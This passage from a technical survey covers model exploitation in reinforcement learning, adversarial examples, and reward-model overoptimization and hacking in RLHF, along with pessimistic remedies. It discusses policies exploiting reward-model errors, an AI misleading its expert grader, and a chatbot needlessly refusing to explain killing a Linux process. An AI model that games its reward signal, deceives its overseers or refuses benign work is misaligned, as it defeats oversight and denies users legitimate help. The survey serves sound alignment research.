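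When Kurutach and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single network on a swimming robot, the predicted return rose during policy optimization while the real return fell. They called this "policy overoptimization", four years before Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern with reward models. Early stopping based on the same network's predictions was not enough, because its errors tended to recur.

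Averaging the networks' predictions worked less well than switching between them, and on Half Cheetah performance still declined late in training with averaging. More surprisingly, stopping each round according to the policy's real performance was not the best rule either. Kurutach and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which made the agent explore too little and learn a worse dynamics model. In online learning, a policy that enters a region where the model is wrong collects the data needed to correct it.

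Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, distinguished noise in the system, which remains however much data the agent collects, from uncertainty due to lack of data, which shrinks as the agent collects more. Each of their five networks outputs a distribution to represent the noise, and disagreement between the networks represents the uncertainty due to lack of data. Their planner simulates each sequence of actions 20 times from the current state, with randomly sampled outcomes, and averages the rewards. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

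On the Half Cheetah task, the method needed 1/8 as much data as soft actor-critic, a strong model-free algorithm, and 1/125 as much as PPO. Ensembles of probabilistic networks generally did best, followed by a single probabilistic network, an ensemble of networks without noise estimates, and a single network without them. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of exploitation, since modeling noise also reduces ordinary overfitting when data is scarce.

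### Short simulations from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, asked how far an agent should simulate at all. They began with a guarantee. Let R be the largest possible reward, ε_m the dynamics model's error per step on past experience, and ε_π the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Both errors are differences in probability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

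f(π) ≥ f̂(π) − 2γR(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4Rε_π/(1 − γ)

The squared term reflects compounding error, and it makes the guarantee very weak. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01 and no change of policy, the deduction is 198R, while the maximum possible return is only 100R if rewards lie between 0 and R.

The MBPO algorithm avoids long simulations. It draws a state from the recorded experience, simulates k steps from there under the current policy, and adds those steps to the policy's training data. Thousands of these short simulations can cover a long task without any of them straying far from the data. Under the worst-case theory, the best choice is k = 0, meaning no simulation at all. In experiments, however, the model's error grew more slowly as the policy changed when the model had more training data. Under a version of the guarantee that uses the model's error under the new policy, k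 can be above zero if that error is small enough.

With an ensemble of networks and short simulations, MBPO reached the same performance on Ant after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic after 3 million. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the simulation length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps gave worse results, even though the model was accurate enough to run that long, and simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

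Hopper also shows that compounding error can occur without exploitation. Janner and colleagues recorded a 450-step sequence of hops and simulated the same actions 1,000 times. The predictions spread out until the regular hopping motion was no longer recognizable. Yet a trained policy's predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. The policy had trained on simulations too short for it to exploit the errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the simulations accordingly.

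*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a safe planning horizon from a definition of exploitability based on rankings. A dynamics model is exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order to the true dynamics. For finite numbers of states and actions, the paper proves that this is practically unavoidable. If policies can vary freely by small amounts, the only models that cannot be exploited are those that rank every pair of policies correctly and those under which all policies are equally good. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. But many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks when the model and reality can disagree by more than ε in both directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, they cannot if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

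H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

where δ is the model's largest error in probability for any state and action. For ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, an error of 0.01 permits a horizon of 11 steps. Cutting the error a hundredfold extends it only to 101. In the worst case, any longer horizon allows a larger disagreement. Engineers can rarely apply the formula directly, because δ includes errors in states that nobody has visited.

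### World-model agents in 2026

Current agents often plan in a compressed representation of their observations, as Ha and Schmidhuber's did. Exploitation is still a recognized problem for these agents. *RENEW* (2026) calls it the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning and proposes using preferences to repair a learned dynamics model.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of model exploitation in an agent that improves its planned actions by following the gradient of the predicted return, although this method might be expected to find the model's errors quickly. On a task in which a two-link arm has to swing upright, predicted and actual returns were close across three training runs, with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, and suggests ensembles as a further safeguard. It reports this comparison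 for only one task, and models of other environments may be less accurate.

Agents that learn from a fixed dataset before they act need stronger protection. Many methods, including MOPO, maximize r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the predicted reward and λu is a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty u. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the most cautious policy did best when agents went on to practice the same task online, but the most optimistic policy did best when the task's dynamics and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four further settings. The paper's method, HiP3, trains a range of policies offline and chooses among them at each step online.

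### Better predictions, worse control

A dynamics model can also lead an agent to choose poor actions without making any plan look better than it is. Suppose a robot's task takes place in 1 percent of the possible states. Model A is off by 10 cm in those states and perfect elsewhere, for an average error of 0.1 cm. Model B is off by 1 cm everywhere. Model A's average error is a tenth of Model B's, but its error in the states the task uses is ten times larger. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to predict the next state while the agent needs high reward.

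One study trained 1,000 dynamics models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for Half Cheetah, and compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward it earned. Models that were more accurate on data from expert behavior tended to earn more, but accuracy on data from the whole state space showed no clear relationship with reward. During training, some pole-balancing models reached their highest reward and then got worse at control while their error on held-out data was still slowly falling.

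An accurate dynamics model can still lead to poor control. In one experiment, an evolutionary search started from a model with which the controller earned a reward of 176. The search changed only the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing predictive accuracy. The reward fell to 98, and accuracy on held-out data improved slightly. This proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The experiment searched for a model that harms control, whereas exploitation occurs when the model is fixed and the search finds a policy that benefits from its errors.

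Giving more weight to data near the best path helped when data was scarce, but models trained only on points very close to that path did worse because they could not handle small deviations. The method also requires the designer to know the best path in advance. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues) instead optimizes the model and the policy jointly. It connects mismatch with exploitation by noting that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many other remedies and describes the question of how best to learn the model as unresolved.

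### From learned dynamics to learned rewards

Lambert and Calandra, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, applied its idea to RLHF in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023). They argue that RLHF has three parts that are optimized or chosen separately, while model-based reinforcement learning has two. Developers train the reward model to agree with labelers, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and judge the result with other tests. Any two of these parts can be mismatched. A reward model that agrees with held-out comparisons may be a poor target for optimization, its scores may not reflect what the tests measure, and a policy may gain reward while losing abilities that the tests check.

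Lambert and Calandra criticize the common assumption that a model improves as long as its reward rises. They note that reward models usually match only 60 to 75 percent of held-out human choices, and that nobody knows how much of the disagreement is noise. Their examples of mismatch include long-winded answers and needless refusals, such as a Llama 2 chat model declining to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Theirs is a position paper, and such examples don't show which part of the training went wrong. If labelers were instructed to reward caution, even a perfectly accurate reward model could lead to the same refusals.

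The analogy with RLHF is limited because the dynamics of text generation are known exactly. A policy can therefore exploit errors in the reward model, but not errors in predicted dynamics. MBPO keeps its simulations short to limit compounding dynamics errors, which do not arise in RLHF even over 1,000 tokens.

Errors in rewards are also mathematically simpler than errors in dynamics. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it. An error in the reward leaves the visit frequencies unchanged, so doubling the error doubles its effect on the predicted value. An error in the dynamics changes the visit frequencies, and its effect can grow much faster. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any two policies that a dynamics model ranks wrongly, some wrong reward function also reverses their order under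 the true dynamics. The converse is false. For instance, in tasks where rewards and policies do not depend on the state, no dynamics error can change a ranking.

The dynamics are exact only within a single answer, which is where standard RLHF stops. If training continued into the next turn of a conversation, the next state would include the user's reply, and a developer who simulated that reply would again rely on a learned dynamics model.

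## Adversarial inputs to learned objectives

Since 2013, researchers in image recognition have studied a related failure by searching for inputs that a trained network gets wrong, often to test its security. Some alignment researchers regard an overoptimized chatbot's answers as inputs of this kind to the reward model, with the policy as the attacker. If they are right, defenses developed for image classifiers may also help reward models, though these defenses have worked poorly on images.

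### Small changes to familiar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the model handled the original correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that produced it:

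minimize ‖r‖, subject to: the network gives x + r the wrong label, and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1

Every network tested misclassified altered versions of every image tried, though the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the altered images.

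Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced this slow search with a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means calculating how its loss L changes with each of its parameters. The same calculation can hold the parameters fixed and show how the loss changes with each pixel. The attack then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

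x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

With ε = 0.25, one digit classifier got 89.4 percent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to networks behaving almost linearly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and every weight is either m or −m. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight raises the score by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about εm√n. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the designed change raises the score by 196m, while random changes typically shift it by about 7m. Many individually negligible changes can therefore add up to a large error. Researchers have not eliminated the problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it in essentially the same way.

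### High scores far from the data

An attacker can also create an input without modifying a real image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from an average image with a little noise and repeatedly changed it to raise the network's confidence in a chosen label, stopping at 99.99 percent. People could not recognize most of the resulting pictures, which the researchers called fooling images. This is the same gradient ascent that designers run on a surrogate, with no limit on how far the search may go.

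Fooling images can be found without gradients. Nguyen and colleagues also used an evolutionary search that relied only on the network's confidence scores, keeping the highest-scoring images and changing them at random. Against a network trained on handwritten digits, the search reached a median confidence of 99.99 percent within 200 generations. Against a network trained on 1.3 million photographs, it reached a median of 21.6 percent after 20,000 generations when it changed pixels independently, and 88.1 percent after 5,000 when it changed small programs that draw regular patterns.

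Their explanation is that a classifier only has to learn the boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part occupied by pictures of starfish, and an image in that region far from the boundaries gets a confident label even if it resembles no photograph. They suggested that a model of how probable an image is could expose such cases, which is the role p(x) plays in CbAS.

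### Is an overoptimized output an adversarial input?

The argument that it is has three premises:

1. The learned objective overrates some inputs.
2. The optimizer searches for inputs with high scores.
3. Overrated inputs are easier to reach than inputs that are truly better.

Together they imply that the optimizer will end up at inputs whose high scores come from the model's errors. This can happen without anyone intending it, unlike adversarial Goodhart, which requires a second agent with its own goals.

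Learned objectives almost certainly overrate some inputs, because they are fitted to limited data, but it is harder to show that a particular input is overrated. The right label for an adversarial image is known in advance, since a picture of a panda with invisible changes is still a picture of a panda. When an unusual protein or chatbot answer gets a high score, the score may be wrong or the input may really be good, and someone has to test it to find out.

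The search for high scores takes different forms. Gradient ascent on a surrogate closely resembles an attack on a classifier. A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't follow the reward model's gradient through its text, because words can't change by tiny amounts. The algorithm draws answers, scores them, and adjusts the policy's parameters along

∇Ĵ = E[f̂(q, x) · ∇log π(x | q)]

where both gradients are with respect to those parameters. The reward model contributes only a number for each answer, so training can reinforce only answers that the policy happens to produce. If an overrated answer has a probability of one in a billion, a run that draws a million answers has about a 0.1 percent chance of encountering it.

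The evolutionary experiments show that scores alone can be enough to find errors, but that it also matters how a search generates candidates. A language model mostly generates fluent text, so many high-scoring strings are practically out of reach, including the extreme token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found. However, this gives less protection during training than the one-in-a-billion calculation suggests, because the policy changes as it learns. An answer that is very rare at first can become common if a series of intermediate answers each scores a little higher than the last.

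Whether errors are easier to reach than improvements depends on the problem and on how far the search has gone. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score rose before it fell, so real improvements came more easily at first. Gradient ascent found excellent DNA sequences on TF Bind 8 but made good robots worse on Ant.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then looked for pairs of answers that the reward model and a gold model ranked in opposite order. The policy's answers produced such a pair for only 7.6 percent of test prompts. A policy trained to find the reward model's errors succeeded on every prompt. By this standard, most outputs of the overoptimized policy were not adversarial inputs.

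| | Adversarial example | Fooling image | Overoptimized output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An input the model handles correctly | Noise or an average image | Known designs, or the initial policy's answers |
| Distance traveled | Too small to notice | Unlimited | Varies with the length of the search and any penalty |
| Evidence of error | The right label has not changed | People see no such object | A new measurement or human judgment |

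Trabucco and colleagues, who work on offline design, call the exploitation of learned objectives "superficially similar" to adversarial examples. Defenses for classifiers often make the learned function smoother, so that a small change to the input cannot change the output much. This is reasonable for images, because a tiny change doesn't alter what an image shows. Trabucco and colleagues cite evidence that robust models also reduce overestimation, but they warn that smoothness may not help in design, where the true objective can itself change abruptly.

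Suppose a robot scores 1, but turning one leg by 0.01 units makes it fall over and score 0. As a defense against adversarial inputs, a smoothness rule prevents the surrogate's prediction from changing by more than 1 per unit. If the surrogate fits the original robot, this rule forces it to overestimate the score of the robot that falls by at least 0.99.

### The dispute over robust graders

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a safe AI system depends on a grader that can withstand optimization. The research nonprofit FAR.AI argued for concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), claiming that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit any current machine-learning system that does a nontrivial task. Most alignment proposals use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check a main system. When the main system is trained to raise a helper's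 score, the training process acts as an attacker. FAR.AI therefore rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF but low to medium for imitation learning, which trains a model to match demonstrations.

FAR.AI argues that more capable graders are not necessarily harder to exploit. Its main evidence comes from the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of games against a superhuman version of the program. Defenses for image classifiers also have a poor record. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes breaking a published defense by changing one character of code. The defended model had classified 92 percent of ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 5 percent under the revised attack.

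FAR.AI's essay gives subjective guesses about when adversarial robustness will be solved: 20 percent before transformative AI, 45 percent after it, and 35 percent never. A follow-up, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), repeats the claim that better robustness would reduce reward hacking by a student model trained on a teacher model's scores.

One could reply that a reward model doesn't have to withstand every attack if people keep labeling the policy's answers. It only has to score the current policy's answers well enough until the next batch of labels. An exploit that becomes common will appear in that batch, and labelers will mark it down. Weak robustness then makes training more expensive but doesn't make it fail. The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues support this view, since fresh comparisons kept exploits temporary.

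According to FAR.AI's essay, continued labeling helps, but a policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. Labeling also fails if the answers that mislead the reward model mislead the labelers too. The disagreement is largely about how well each correction generalizes. A few batches of labels may be enough if labeling one exploit teaches the reward model to recognize similar ones, but people may never catch up if each label removes only a single exploit. Experience with small models or games can't show which will happen with systems whose work is hard for people to judge.

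In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner rejected the search for a robust grader. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". A developer who wants an AI to make diamonds could give it the goal of finding plans that an expert would rate as producing many diamonds. That AI has a reason to mislead the expert, and a powerful enough search will find a way. An AI whose goal is to make diamonds may overrate a plan by accident, but it has no reason to look for plans that mislead its own judgment, because those plans produce no diamonds. Turner accepts that developers may use an imperfect grader in training, provided that getting high grades doesn't become the trained AI's goal.

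The difficulty with this argument is how to give the AI the right goal. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the AI for them, the AI may learn to want pictures and pursue them effectively. The grader's error then causes harm through training instead of through the choice of plans. Turner answers that an agent's values can be somewhat off and still lead to good results, whereas a grader facing an unlimited search has to be right about every plan. This answer is more convincing for an AI whose desire for diamonds is slightly weak than for one that strongly desires pictures of them. Real searches are also limited, so a grader only has to be right about the plans its optimizer can find.

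Turner's argument concerns what a trained agent is trying to do, but overoptimization in RLHF doesn't depend on the agent's goals. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training made high-scoring answers more likely, including answers that scored highly by mistake. The policies were not capable of manipulating the reward model on purpose. Even a policy that starts with good goals can get worse if a developer keeps training it against a frozen reward model.

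Despite different starting points, FAR.AI and Turner both doubt that robustness is achievable in time. FAR.AI most favors alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable helper systems. Other researchers have tried to make reward models harder to exploit.

### Adversarial training of reward models

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled adversarial inputs to a model's training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a classifier of handwritten digits to reduce the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86 to 90 percent. The altered images needed no new labeling because each kept the label of its original. This method of labeling doesn't work for new answers given to a reward model, which have no original to take a label from.

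Bukharin and colleagues infer the label from disagreement between two reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning to find answers that the target model f̂₁ scores highly and a second model f̂₂ scores low. The adversary's reward for an answer x is

f̂₁(q, x) − λ · f̂₂(q, x), if f̂₁(q, x) is above the initial policy's average for that prompt

and f̂₁(q, x) − C otherwise, where C is large enough to make the second case always worse. The weight λ is typically greater than 1. With λ = 2, an answer that the models score at 2 and −1 earns the adversary 4 points, while an answer that both score at 2 earns −2.

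The researchers keep answers on which the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. They pair each one with an ordinary answer that scores above average and label the ordinary answer as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

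Disagreement predicts quality well only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among the initial policy's answers and −0.70 among the adversary's. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against each of three leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. If training pairs for those models had the same error rate, up to a fifth of the labels would be wrong.

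Bukharin and colleagues report that RLHF could run for three times as many steps with their reward models as with conventional ones before reward hacking appeared. This is useful evidence because it comes from the kind of optimization the reward models are meant to withstand. But tripling the number of steps before reward hacking does not necessarily triple the improvement in the answers.

The method tends to miss errors that both reward models share, because the adversary gets little reward for answers that both overrate. Such errors may be common. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two photograph classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, each gave the other's fooling images the same label about 64 percent of the time. The two reward models in Bukharin and colleagues' controlled experiment differed only in the order of their training data, so the adversary's failure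 after two rounds doesn't show that few errors remained.

Earlier results on images also suggest caution about repeated rounds of adversarial retraining. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifier 15 times with fooling images as an extra class, and evolutionary search still found new images that it misclassified with 99.99 percent confidence. For the photograph classifier, one round reduced the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same drawing method as fooling images, so it had partly learned to detect the method. A reward model could similarly learn to penalize an adversary's style, even in good answers.

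Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) take another route to reliable labels in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They make altered copies of existing answers, either by small edits or by inserting unrelated text. Such changes should not make an answer better, so the copy x̃ should not outscore the original x. When it does, training adds the penalty

w · max(0, f̂(q, x̃) − f̂(q, x))²

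where w sets the penalty's strength. They combine this with training on small changes to the numerical representations of words, which can vary continuously even though words cannot. The combination was more robust than the individual methods, in some cases even against the attack that a single method had been designed to resist.

Tamber and colleagues tested their models with up to 512 rounds of edits, scoring 256 candidates in each round. They found that weaker attacks could make a model look more robust than it was. They also used the reward models for RLHF, and report that the combined training reduced reward hacking and produced better-aligned policies.

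An adversarial policy can explore further from the data than altered copies of existing answers, which stay fairly close to it, but the labels for the policy's outputs are less certain. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes continuously training the reward model and the policy against each other as unstable, because the policy is trained against a different reward model at each stage and may not settle. Trabucco and colleagues avoid the need for labels by training a surrogate to give lower scores to the inputs that gradient ascent finds.

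## Conservative objectives in offline reinforcement learning and design

Trabucco and colleagues' approach belongs to a family of methods that researchers in offline reinforcement learning and design developed mainly in 2020 and 2021. These methods are pessimistic, meaning that they choose by a lower bound on each option's value instead of by the best estimate. If the bounds are valid, they can underestimate an option's value but not overestimate it, which rules out the errors that an optimizer exploits.

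### Choosing by a lower bound

Suppose an engineer has to pick one of three options using past measurements, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The average of N measurements has a standard error of 1/√N. The engineer subtracts two standard errors from each option's average to get a lower bound.

| Option | Measurements | Average | Two standard errors | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
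| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| B | 25 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Option C has the highest average only because its single measurement was lucky. An engineer who picks the option with the highest lower bound instead chooses B and gets 1.2, rather than the 0.1 that C gives.

A short argument shows what pessimism guarantees. Let u(x) be the amount subtracted from the estimate for option x, and assume that no estimate is wrong by more than that amount. If x̂ is the option with the highest lower bound and x is any other option, then

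f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − u(x̂) ≥ f̂(x) − u(x) ≥ f(x) − 2u(x)

The first inequality holds because x̂'s lower bound is valid, the second because x̂ has the highest lower bound, and the third because x's estimate is too low by at most u(x). The chosen option is therefore worse than x by at most twice the uncertainty about x. In the example, the choice can be worse than A by at most 0.4, but worse than C by as much as 4. If C had really been worth 3, which its one measurement doesn't rule out, the engineer would still have picked B and ended up with 1.8 less than C offered.

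The guarantee doesn't depend on uncertainty about bad options, although that uncertainty can ruin a choice based on averages. Suppose one option is worth 1 and known precisely, while 100 others are worth 0 and measured once each, with a standard error of 1. The good option has the highest average only if all 100 measurements fall below 1, which happens about once in 30 million times. If the engineer subtracts three standard errors from each average, a worthless option wins only if its measurement exceeds 4, and the chance of that happening for any of the 100 is 0.3 percent. The problem with averages is the optimizer's curse with unequal amounts of noise. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls it spurious correlation, because the choice and the estimation errors depend on the same data.

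The lower bounds have to hold for all the options at once. With 1,000 options, subtracting two standard errors from each estimate is not enough, because some of the estimates will almost certainly be too high by more than that. To be 95 percent sure that every bound holds, the engineer has to subtract about 3.9 standard errors. Jin and colleagues point out that online algorithms add this term instead of subtracting it, to encourage exploration.

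### Pessimistic dynamics models

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built pessimism into MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulations that begin in recorded states. Their method replaces the reward at each simulated step with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u is an upper limit on the dynamics model's error for that state and action, and λ converts the error into units of reward. The policy may still enter unfamiliar states if the reward there is worth the penalty.

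The penalty follows from an exact formula for how much the model overstates a policy's value. Let V(s) be the true return that policy π earns from state s. Let G(s, a) be the average of V over the next states the model predicts, minus its average over the real next states. Then

f̂(π) − f(π) = γ · E[G(s₀, a₀) + γ · G(ŝ₁, a₁) + γ² · G(ŝ₂, a₂) + …]

where the sum follows the simulated path. Nobody can calculate G, because V is unknown. But if rewards lie between −R and R, then V is at most R/(1 − γ) in size, and G is at most u · R/(1 − γ), where u is the total difference between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state. With λ = γR/(1 − γ), the penalized return is therefore a lower bound on the true return. Yu and colleagues prove that the best policy under the penalized reward, π̂, satisfies

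f(π̂) ≥ f(π) − 2λ · U(π) for every policy π

where U(π) is the discounted total of u along π's simulated path. This is the three-option guarantee with λ · U(π) as the uncertainty.

The theoretical penalty is too large to use. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore leave λ for the user to set. They also replace u with a quantity they can compute, the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". It measures the noise the networks predict in the outcome, and they may all predict little noise in a region with no training data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original work tried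 only this noise-based measure, and that later researchers tested other ensemble measures in MOPO.

MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets from simulated robots. The penalty helped most clearly when an ant robot had to run at a 30-degree angle using data from policies trained to run straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO scored 14, while the best run in the data scored 2,312. On a similar task, in which a robot trained to run had to jump, MOPO scored 4,017, MBPO 2,971 and the best recorded run 1,809. Because MOPO outscored the best recorded run on both tasks, its pessimism didn't confine the policy to what the data already contained.

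Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. They train four networks on the same data and measure their largest disagreement about the next state:

u(s, a) = the largest distance between any two networks' predictions

If u(s, a) is below a threshold, the simulation continues as usual. Otherwise it moves to an artificial HALT state, where the agent stays permanently and receives a reward of −κ at every step. In the theoretical version, κ is the size of the worst possible reward, and a state-action pair counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α.

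Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this altered simulation can exceed its true value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors about the starting state. As with the guarantee for MBPO, the squared term makes the limit weak. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01 it is 198R, while the best and worst possible returns are only 200R apart. But in the experiments, the simulated value never substantially exceeded the true one. Performance rose almost steadily with the cut-off. Planning without it worked well at first, but on three of the four robots performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

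With unlimited data and a perfect planner, MOReL's policy falls short of the best policy's return by at most γᵀ times the full range of returns, where T is the number of steps before the best policy takes an unknown action. For γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.7 percent of the range if T is 500 and 90 percent if T is 10.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the two methods as working similarly, apart from this choice between a cut-off and a penalty. Yu and colleagues argue for the penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. If a plan crosses one uncertain state on its way to a long, well-understood path, MOPO applies its penalty once, while MOReL ends the simulation at that state. But if the model is wrong about where that state leads, the rest of the simulated path is wrong too, and one moderate penalty may not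 be enough.

On the 12 datasets, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The methods differ in more than the penalty, so the scores don't show which form of pessimism is better. Both forms are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulations in unreliable regions, as MOReL does, but gives a reward of zero afterward instead of a large negative one. Ending with zero is pessimistic only if the agent could not have expected negative rewards from continuing.

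### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Many offline methods have no dynamics model. They learn a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. For a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. The data may contain no example of a′ in that state. Because the policy favors actions with high Q values, it tends to pick actions that Q overrates, and the target passes the error back to earlier states.

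Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss that lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the recorded ones:

L = α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Both averages use recorded states, but E_π uses the policy's actions and E_D uses the recorded actions. The number α sets how conservative the objective is. Adding the new term takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

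The effect is easiest to see in a task with one state and one step, where the target is just the reward r(a). Let p(a) be the share of the data in which action a appears and π(a) the probability that the policy takes it. Setting the derivative of L with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

Q(a) = r(a) − α · (π(a)/p(a) − 1)

Suppose the first action is worth 1 and makes up 90 percent of the data, the second is worth 2 and makes up the rest, and the policy takes each half the time. With α = 1, the learned values are 1.44 and −2. The first action is overestimated, but the policy's average value is estimated at −0.28, below the true 1.5. Conservative Q-learning thus gives a lower bound on the policy's average value, but not on the value of every action. Kumar and colleagues prove this for the general case, provided that α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The required α shrinks as the data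 grow. Without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, the bound would hold for every action, but it would be lower than necessary.

In the same example, conservatism reverses the order of the two actions, so a policy that follows these values will choose the worse one. With α = 0.1, the learned values are 1.04 and 1.6, which are in the correct order.

For an action that never appears in the data, the one-step formula divides by zero. The loss has no squared-error term for that action, so it keeps falling as the action's value falls. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the data contain every action the policy might take. A common version of the method replaces E_π[Q] with the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all actions. This mainly lowers the highest values and has little effect on an action once its value is far below the rest.

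Kumar and colleagues report that their method often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, especially on data from a mixture of policies. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the method's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random behavior in expert data rose. The one-step formula suggests that this happens because the penalty is larger for actions that are rarer in the data, so it lowers the values of good actions most when good behavior is rare. For a policy that always takes the expert's action, the penalty lowers that action's value by α if the action makes up half the data, and by 9α if it makes up a tenth. Having fewer expert examples to learn from could also explain part of the decline.

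### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues carried the idea over to design. Their conservative objective models, or COMs, use the same kind of loss:

L = α · (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]) + ½ · E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²]

The last term is ordinary regression. E_D is an average over the recorded designs, and E_μ is an average over designs found by gradient ascent on the surrogate. To find these, the algorithm starts from a recorded design, takes 50 steps uphill on the current surrogate, and keeps the end point. Training lowers the surrogate's score at the end points. It also raises the score on the recorded designs, so that the first term doesn't lower all predictions. The algorithm repeats the ascent throughout training because the surrogate is wrong about different designs as it changes.

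The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps. Using the same number keeps the search within the region where training has lowered the scores.

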